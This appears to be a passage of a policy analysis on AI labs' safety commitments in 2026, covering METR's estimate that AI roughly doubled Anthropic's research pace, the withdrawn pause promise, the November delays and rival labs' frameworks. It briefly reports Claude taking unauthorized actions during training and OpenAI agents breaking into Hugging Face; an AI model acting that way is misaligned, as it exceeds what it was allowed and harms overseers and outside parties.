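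The interval makes it unlikely that nothing has changed, but it doesn't show whether the company is above or below 2. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

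Outsiders would have had trouble detecting the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone are also consistent with a one-time jump in progress with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. If he is right, anyone who tracks only public releases will see an acceleration late and may mistake it for a single good model.

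METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 if the pace is 1.9 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speedup when it began in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic is therefore much closer to reaching the threshold by doubling the pace of progress than by replacing its staff.

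Mowshowitz was surprised that the finding surprised so many people, including METR's own team. He recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The finding is somewhat more believable because METR reported more acceleration than it expected, rather than confirming its own forecast. But it covers tasks with clear right answers, and METR is unsure how far it applies to messier work. Some news coverage omitted that limit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

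### "Less than a factor of 2"

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that it agreed with the conclusion but that the report's evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more important objection was that Anthropic was watching for the wrong thing, because AI might speed up research a great deal well before it could do all of it.

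By August, Anthropic was reporting directly on how much AI was speeding up research. Its *Risk Report* (2026) said that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its products, as Benzinga (2026) reported. Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster but did not believe it had doubled the pace. The company was less sure of that upper limit than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

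The public version of the report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". The private version, which Anthropic gave to METR, expressed more concern. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

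The public wording was strictly true, but it would also have been true if the estimate had been 1.2, and few readers would have guessed 1.97. Anthropic might have chosen this wording to avoid alarm, or because it believed its estimate was too high, as it had written in private. The omission counts somewhat against Anthropic's candour, but the company gave an outside evaluator the less flattering version and let it publish the comparison, which a company determined to hide the number would be unlikely to do.

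METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic then changed its position within about two weeks, in documents written for people buying its shares. A company selling shares to the public in the United States files a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, including a list of risks to the business. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared Anthropic's original filing with its two amendments and with the system card, or safety report, for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2.

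| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past failed to notice an acceleration until afterward |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
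| November 10 | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, going by its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models |

In the last version Anthropic also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The system card and the final prospectus can both be true, even though they seem to conflict, because Anthropic was judging different things. In the card, it was judging a single model, which did not seem close to replacing its research staff. In the prospectus, it was judging the company's pace and, as the policy allows, relied on its expectations "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and its forecasts are among the material that METR could not publish, so the public cannot see the evidence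 behind the determination.

Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong reason not to invent the claim. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, and many investors would be pleased to hear that AI is speeding up a company's research. The disclosure is still decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect the pace to double. We can't infer much about their character from it, because a sincere lab and a purely commercial one would both have had reasons to disclose the acceleration nine days before trading began.

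### Why the evidence arrives late

Anthropic said in the prospectus that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", which show a change after it has happened. A new model's benchmark score reflects research done months earlier, and because a single high score could be luck, it takes several models to establish a faster trend.

Suppose a lab finishes a model every three months, its pace doubles on January 1, and it wants to see three models before it trusts the new trend. It has to wait until the end of September, and by then it has made eighteen months of progress at its old pace. A lab that waits for proof will therefore make its safety decision long after the research that made it necessary. This is the best argument for letting expectations count as evidence.

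Leading indicators come sooner, but they measure what goes into research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) found that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implied that researchers were getting more than twice as much done. (This is Kwa's own opinion, and others at METR disagree.) In the simple model above, a doubling would raise the overall pace to only about 1.2 times normal, so a large increase in code is compatible with a modest change in progress.

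Staff impressions of productivity are also hard to convert into a measure of research speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. On one straightforward reading, the claim means that Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical employees had no AI but could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood Research thought a gain that large was very unlikely at the time.

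Capability tests are not keeping up either. On November 20, METR published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Did Anthropic cross the line earlier, or not at all?

Cotra concluded on November 6, four days before Anthropic made its own determination, that the company had already crossed the threshold. She had neither worked on METR's assessment nor seen the redacted parts. The threshold in Anthropic's policy is a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI, and METR had found that the pace had about doubled and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Her conclusion is compatible with that of the researchers who leaned against a crossing in July, since she had three more months of progress to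 consider. Because the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling, her reading is hard to fault if METR's estimate is about right.

The most interesting doubt is whether coding agents caused the speedup. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. The cause then was reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way in 2024, but they did by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the frontier as a whole is not moving four times as fast as it originally did. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of reasoning training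 a year after OpenAI.

This fits several of METR's findings. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably helped start the acceleration, and its estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR also says it could be wrong if the historical rate was unusually slow, as it would have been for a time at a company that was late to reasoning training. METR would reply that AI now sustains the faster pace, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgment, so the public cannot tell how well it answers the objection.

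Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the speedup but attributes less than half of it to AI. If AI makes researchers faster, they can test more ideas, and the company has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments. These chips are separate from the growth in training computation that METR ruled out. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. If labour and experimental computation grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a log scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion.

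That suggests limits on experimental computation could slow the process, which is relevant to regulation. It matters less for the threshold, because a share just under half can still be substantial and, according to Tadepalli, the company bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster.

Even a confirmed doubling would not show that AI progress will keep accelerating on its own. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He takes METR's report as strong evidence that the first stage is powerful and that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He changed his mind only a little about the second stage, because a shortage of computation for experiments might not slow progress until later.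 On his analysis, sceptics who doubt that AI labour caused the faster progress must accept that ordinary research effort yielded more than people expected, which strengthens the case for the third stage.

The next year of index scores should help distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI's pace rose once in 2024 and then held roughly steady. If Anthropic's does the same, that would favour nostalgebraist's explanation, but only weakly, because the pace would also stay steady if AI help grew just fast enough to offset harder problems. A second clear rise that no new training method explained would be much stronger evidence that AI is speeding up research. Outsiders could see such a rise in the public index, but only some months after it began.

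## What did Anthropic do when it reached its own research-automation threshold?

Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026 that it had reached the research-automation threshold. In 2023 it had promised to stop making its models more capable whenever its safeguards fell behind, but it withdrew that promise less than nine months before reaching the threshold, so no rule required it to stop. It did not stop, but on November 30 it announced several measures that would slow it down.

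### The promise to pause

Anthropic built the first version of its policy, from September 2023, around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. The more dangerous a model's capabilities, the higher its level and the stricter the protection it required against theft and misuse. Anthropic expected some of this protection to require research breakthroughs. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could scale faster than it could meet the requirements.

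Anthropic used "scaling" to mean making AI systems more capable by any method, whether more computation or better algorithms. A pause would therefore have stopped much of its research as well as its large training runs. The company also wrote that if other companies' models posed a risk of catastrophe, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed for looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

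Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government's call for such policies, describes the promise to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy. It also says that Anthropic was adopting the policy unilaterally.

The 2023 text had no threshold for automated research, but Anthropic added one in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into two levels, one for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and one for AI that dramatically accelerated progress, and set required safeguards for each. It also loosened the policy. From October 2024 a footnote let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection. In May 2025 it decided that its ASL-3 security measures did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. The main promise survived these changes, and that month Anthropic still introduced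 the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Version 3.0, from February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the strictest safeguards to its recommendations for the industry.

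| Situation | Policy of September 2023 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind capabilities | Anthropic pauses scaling or delays release | Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |
| Rivals carry on without safeguards | No excuse for Anthropic, short of an extreme emergency | Anthropic has no duty to delay |
| Anthropic is clearly in the lead | The same duty to pause | Anthropic delays, but only while it has a significant lead |

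Anthropic explained the change partly by what it had learned about thresholds. It had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous capability, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had reached one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models existed by the time such studies ended.

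Governments had meanwhile turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for the highest levels also looked impossible for one company to build. The research institute RAND has defined a security standard, SL5, for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against the most capable states, and considers it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels in a way it could easily meet, but rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

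Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer pauses and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quoted, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

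Critics answered that this was the situation in which the promise mattered. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust, since Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Others complained that people had made career decisions partly because of that commitment. Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks such specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. He was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

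The critics are right about the safeguards. Anthropic wrote the 2023 promise for the case in which it could not yet build the safeguards it needed, so the difficulty of building them is no reason to drop the promise. The argument about rivals is much stronger, because pausing alone might leave the world less safe. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and it admitted in the February text that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it could have kept the promise until it did.

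The new policy does have one advantage. Under the old one, a company that declared a threshold crossed might have had to halt its own work, which gave it a strong reason to find the evidence inconclusive. Anthropic declared in November that it had reached the research-automation threshold, when its policy did not require it to seriously disrupt its work as a result. It might have been slower to do so under the 2023 rules.

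### What the policy still requires

In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic lists what it plans to do at this threshold whatever other companies do:

- It will run ambitious research projects on protection against the world's best-resourced attackers.
- It will keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems.
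- It will assess Claude's alignment systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings and partly by testing whether its own audits would catch a problem.
- It will become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them.
- It will publish risk reports on this work, and have at least one expert and disinterested outside party review them.

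None of this obliges Anthropic to stop training. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company commits at this threshold to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic calls these goals public targets rather than hard commitments, so it has promised to pursue them but not to reach them.

The recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. Anthropic thinks a developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong case that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its models. The developer should also be able to rule out misuse by its own insiders, including the chief executive, and show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing these risks, but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about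 the safety level of AI this advanced".

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. In the first, it has such a model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It would then delay until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It would then delay until its own protection was at least as good as theirs.

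Neither situation seems to match November 2026. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody would soon catch up. Nor has anyone shown that all its competitors have contained the risk. In April, Anthropic made explicit that in every other case it would only "strongly consider" pausing. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

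So Anthropic was free to continue at full speed, which makes its decision to slow down more informative than if the policy had required it.

### What Anthropic announced on November 30

Anthropic's best-known measure was to delay pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. It had planned to start pretraining its next model in November and has postponed this by at least six weeks, to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the explanation that Anthropic had decided the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", and wanted the weeks to improve both. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race this close. He will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training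 of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

He also says that no safety or security incident caused the delay, nor did any credible concern that one had occurred. The explanation does not mention the research-automation threshold. Anthropic made the two decisions at about the same time, and both concern more powerful models, but it is an inference that one led to the other.

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment and other safety and security projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Those teams make the models more capable, so the move takes people away from that work as well as adding them to safety.

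The measure closest to the threshold is a 14-day waiting period, during which Anthropic will not use a new frontier model to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days at first, about four to six times as long. Anthropic is adopting the wait as an experiment, and Amodei describes the measures as a whole as "first steps" that the company hopes to formalise over time.

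Finally, Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Rojas reports that the pretraining delay concerns an unreleased, more powerful generation and leaves the current models available, so customers can keep using Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, one day before telling investors that it had reached the threshold and three weeks before announcing the pause.

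This order of events makes the release pause less costly than it sounds. Anthropic had just released a new product, and a model whose pretraining starts in January would not have been ready to sell in December anyway. The pause costs more if Anthropic already has a better model it could have sold, and it may well have one, since METR's data covered unreleased models. But a pause on general release does not stop the company from using such a model for its own research, which is where the danger of automated AI research lies.

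Anthropic had paused some training earlier in the year for a different reason. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company stopped some reinforcement learning after those actions and had resumed most of it by September 1. Some high-risk environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises, stayed closed until staff could review them or update the monitoring tools. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A company that sells its models has commercial reasons to stop and repair them when they misbehave, and both companies did so that summer. The November delay is stronger evidence about Anthropic because no such emergency prompted it.

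### How much time the measures buy

The six-week delay is the measure that made headlines, but it probably does the least to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that it sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and has built a model of how AI research might speed up. He thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

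Two or three days is about 6 percent of six weeks. The rest of the time is not lost, because Anthropic's staff can still run experiments and look for better algorithms with help from the models they already have. When the training run starts in January, it can use whatever they have discovered. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this an "algorithmic overhang" and gives it as a reason to restrict the use of new models rather than their training.

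A waiting period restricts their use. Suppose a lab finishes a new model that would speed up its research, but has to wait before using it. It continues with the previous model, so it loses only the difference between the two. As long as the wait ends before the next model is ready, the time lost is:

extra time = w × (1 − s_old / s_new)

Here w is the length of the wait, s_old is the speed of research with the previous model and s_new is the speed with the new one. If the new model makes research one and a half times as fast, a 14-day wait sets the lab back 14 × (1 − 1/1.5), or about 4.7 days. If it makes research only 10 percent faster, the wait sets the lab back about 1.3 days. The lab has to wait again with every new model, so the delays add up. After six models that each make research one and a half times as fast, the lab is 28 days behind.

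This arithmetic only illustrates the mechanism, which the AI Futures Project's model represents in much more detail. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's latest version to estimate the delay to superintelligence. Lifland had looked at two earlier milestones, so the figures differ:

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
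|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI can fully automate AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can fully automate AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
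| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The estimates are consistent with each other, but this is not independent confirmation because they come from the same project's model. Later milestones are delayed more in total because a lab has gone through more waits before reaching them. Longer waits also cause longer delays, though with diminishing returns. A 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days for each day of waiting, while a 60-day wait delays it by 2.1 days for each day. Lifland warns that his figures are the middle of a very wide range.

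His figures also depend on generous assumptions. For the longer wait, he assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Anthropic has promised the 14-day wait as an experiment, and the estimates for it hold only if the company continues it while AI takes over AI research. If Anthropic counted only major new generations as new models, it could use many smaller improvements without waiting. annawang suggests comparing each version with the last one that completed its wait, so that a lab cannot escape the rule by advancing in small steps. The lab would also send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights when the wait starts, so that an outsider could check the dates.

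If only Anthropic waits, it delays the field by at most its lead over the next company. A rival that is two weeks behind and does not wait would reach the milestone at most two weeks after Anthropic would have, however long Anthropic held back.

Amodei argued in September that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 14-day wait would gain about a tenth of a year and the 60-day version about a third. Even if every company adopted the wait that Amodei wants the law to require, they would need much stronger measures to gain a year.

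These estimates cover only delay. Anthropic also intends to use the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal before it has a more capable model. If it succeeds, the delay could be worth much more than two or three days. Nobody has estimated this benefit, which depends on what the company achieves by January.

### A costly step, a cheap gesture or a rehearsal?

Amodei's "very substantial" and Lifland's estimate of two to three days can both be accurate. Customers may get the next Claude six weeks later than planned, which could cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. But if its research falls only a few days behind, the delay is a moderate commercial sacrifice that barely changes Anthropic's position in the longer race.

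Anthropic may have sacrificed less than that. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether it had just finished pretraining one generation and would spend the time on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out, because they know about the original November date only from Amodei's disclosure. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, believes that safety problems forced OpenAI to slow down by a similar amount this autumn, and that Chinese companies have started to fall behind. If he is right, Anthropic gave up very little of its lead. Investors did not seem worried, since the shares rose 15.9 percent that day.

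Dearnaley nevertheless considers the measures a sacrifice, mainly because of the staff transfers. The transfers are also the hardest part to fake, because more than 100 people know whether their jobs have changed, and their colleagues know whether work on the next model has stopped. A third commenter expects someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic used the delay as cover for racing ahead. It is less clear how much the transfers slow Anthropic down, since that depends on how many people remain on the affected teams and how much of their work Claude can now do.

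Lifland values the 14-day wait partly as practice. Even a short wait forces a company to decide which models count as new, keep its researchers from using them, and find out how this affects their work. If a law later requires 60 days, or an emergency makes a much longer halt necessary, Anthropic will already know how to do it. This benefit alone is too small to justify the measure, but the lessons would be useful to other companies and legislators if Anthropic published them.

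Some critics accept that the steps are sincere but find them inadequate. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and would prefer a pause in AI research as soon as possible while America negotiates with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the measures because he thinks Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to adopt better practices. He considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

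Dearnaley defends the company's refusal to stop alone with a hypothetical example. In this example, things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and a 60 percent chance if someone else does, so the chance falls by 20 percentage points if Anthropic drops out and the others carry on. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the gap between the two numbers. If Anthropic's chance were 62 percent, staying in the race would gain only two points, and the extra speed it brings to the field could easily cancel that gain. Mowshowitz's low opinion of Anthropic's practices is a reason to suspect that the gap is small.

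The November measures probably share a cause, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence for the restraint claim than the short delay in the earlier example. That delay left an undecided observer about 67 percent confident that the lab accepts real losses for safety. The withdrawal of the promise in February is evidence against the claim, because a lab that expected to keep the promise despite the losses had less reason to withdraw it than a lab that did not.

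The delay resembles what Anthropic promised in 2023. The company judged that its safeguards were not good enough for the next generation of models and postponed training them. But a pause under the 2023 policy would also have covered work on better algorithms, which is the part that AI is now speeding up. Anthropic has shown that it will postpone a training run when no rule or incident forces it to, but it has not yet stopped the research that took it over the threshold.

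## What do safety-motivated labs do when a rival moves ahead?

When Anthropic announced its November measures, its best model was roughly level with OpenAI's. Holding back is harder for a lab that has fallen behind, because customers leave for a better product while the lab waits. Suppose a rival releases a model three weeks before a lab finishes an equally good one, and the lab's safety testing takes six weeks. Customers then have nine weeks to switch, or six if the lab halves its testing.

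A safety-motivated lab has another reason to hurry. Amodei says the race to the top works better from the front, so a trailing lab loses influence as well as revenue. If its leaders also believe that the company ahead is less careful, they can sincerely conclude that catching up is the safest thing to do. Critics expect the lab to weaken its safeguards at this point, even if its leaders mean well. Supporters have to expect the safeguards to mostly stay in place, because otherwise the restraint claim fails when restraint is hardest.

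A trailing lab sometimes has a good reason to relax its precautions. If a rival has already released a more capable model with weak safeguards, criminals can use that one, so the lab's own release adds little danger. Companies call this added danger *marginal risk*. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled AI is a new danger even if one already exists.

### What the written rules require

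The most demanding promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI feared that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, still listed this clause among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

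OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that rival instead. But OpenAI itself judges whether the rival is careful enough and whether it will get to AGI first. When companies are a few months apart, each can honestly expect to be first, so the condition for helping may never be met.

Altman (2026) published a new list of principles in April, *Our principles*, which does not mention the clause. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, which goes slightly beyond the text. *Our principles* does not repeal the charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before proceeding, but this forecast of cooperation is a much weaker commitment than a promise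 to stop competing. He also promises to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, so his silence about the old promise is hard to defend.

The charter covers a careful rival that is ahead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

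The clause drew criticism when it appeared. Fortune (2025) quoted Tegmark's response to the line "we may adjust our requirements", which comes from OpenAI's announcement *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The next sentence of the announcement gives the conditions for doing so. Enforcement is the more serious weakness, because OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the company's Safety Advisory Group, although the board can reverse it.

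The condition about staying more protective prevents one kind of downward spiral, because two labs that both follow it can't use each other as an excuse to weaken their safeguards. But both can still lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company in the market.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) attaches fewer conditions. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google says that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This passage does not require Google to announce that it used the argument, or to stay safer than the rival. For models that could automate AI research, Google does not list rivals' models among the factors for deployment safeguards,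 which makes sense if the danger is loss of control. Google may still judge its protection of these models against theft adequate because similar models have the same level of protection.

Anthropic has no specific rule for what to do when a less careful rival is ahead, and its promise to delay while it leads no longer applies once it is overtaken. If it justifies going ahead by arguing that it adds little to an industry-wide risk that is already high, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Outsiders could check that report, although Anthropic could redact some of it.

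| Rule | When it applies | What the company must or may do | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | A careful rival is close to AGI first | Stop competing and assist | Binds, but OpenAI judges the trigger |
| OpenAI, rival clause | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards | Permits, with conditions |
| OpenAI, "Critical" threshold | OpenAI's own model becomes extremely dangerous | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Binds |
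| Google, misuse | Similar public models have few safeguards | Count its own added risk as low | Permits |
| Anthropic, in the lead | No competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it has contained the risk | Binds while the lead lasts |
| Anthropic, safe competitors | All relevant competitors have contained the risk | Match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary | Binds |
| Anthropic, better methods | A rival has a much better safeguard at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Binds to an effort, with no duty to delay |

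A trailing lab's safety commitments bind it mostly when the leader is careful. If the leader is careless, OpenAI's and Google's written policies allow them to relax their precautions, while Anthropic has to explain itself but doesn't have to stop.

People disagree about whether labs' promises to delay always depended on their rivals delaying too. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader quoted an earlier essay on such commitments, which said that companies would delay "if needed". The reader thought it would be "kinda weird" if this meant that they would delay unless others did not. But the essay also warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce across the board. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic board member described the old approach as tying the company to the mast. The comparison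 fits, because Odysseus had his sailors tie him up knowing that he would want to get free when he heard the Sirens, and a promise to delay is meant to hold against temptations such as a rival's success.

OpenAI's "Critical" rule is the only binding rule in the table that has visibly stopped work. In August 2026 the company said that Astra, a model it had not yet released, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and it paused some development for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at that threshold, and that the company had never before paused development over safety. The pause is evidence that a written rule can make a lab stop, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the framework calls for a halt to "further development" and OpenAI paused only parts of it. The pause also followed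 the Hugging Face break-in, which gave the company a separate reason to stop.

### Claude and ChatGPT, 2022

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Anthropic was still reserving its first version of Claude for safety research. Anthropic released Claude to the public on March 14, 2023, about a year after training that version.

The delay was probably expensive, because Anthropic was a young company with no other product and ChatGPT soon became one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever. But Anthropic held back while it was ahead of what the public could use, and released Claude only after a rival had released its own chatbot. By then a release added less to the race and waiting cost the company more, so both sides of the dispute would have predicted the release.

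Google's conduct makes it harder to tell from this case whether safety motives changed what Anthropic did. Google had announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from general release, partly because errors could damage its reputation. After ChatGPT came out, The New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public on March 21, 2023, one week after Anthropic released Claude. Google, which was protecting its search business, had therefore followed nearly the same schedule as Anthropic, a start-up that feared catastrophe. The best reason to give Anthropic some credit is that it gave up more by waiting, since it had no search business to protect.

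The safety benefit was also limited. Other companies began copying ChatGPT within months, so Anthropic's restraint postponed the chatbot race by at most six to nine months. Outsiders do not know whether the 2022 version of Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, or whether Anthropic had enough computing capacity to serve millions of people.

### DeepSeek, January 2025

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding, at a much lower price. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Altman called the model impressive and promised to "pull up some releases".

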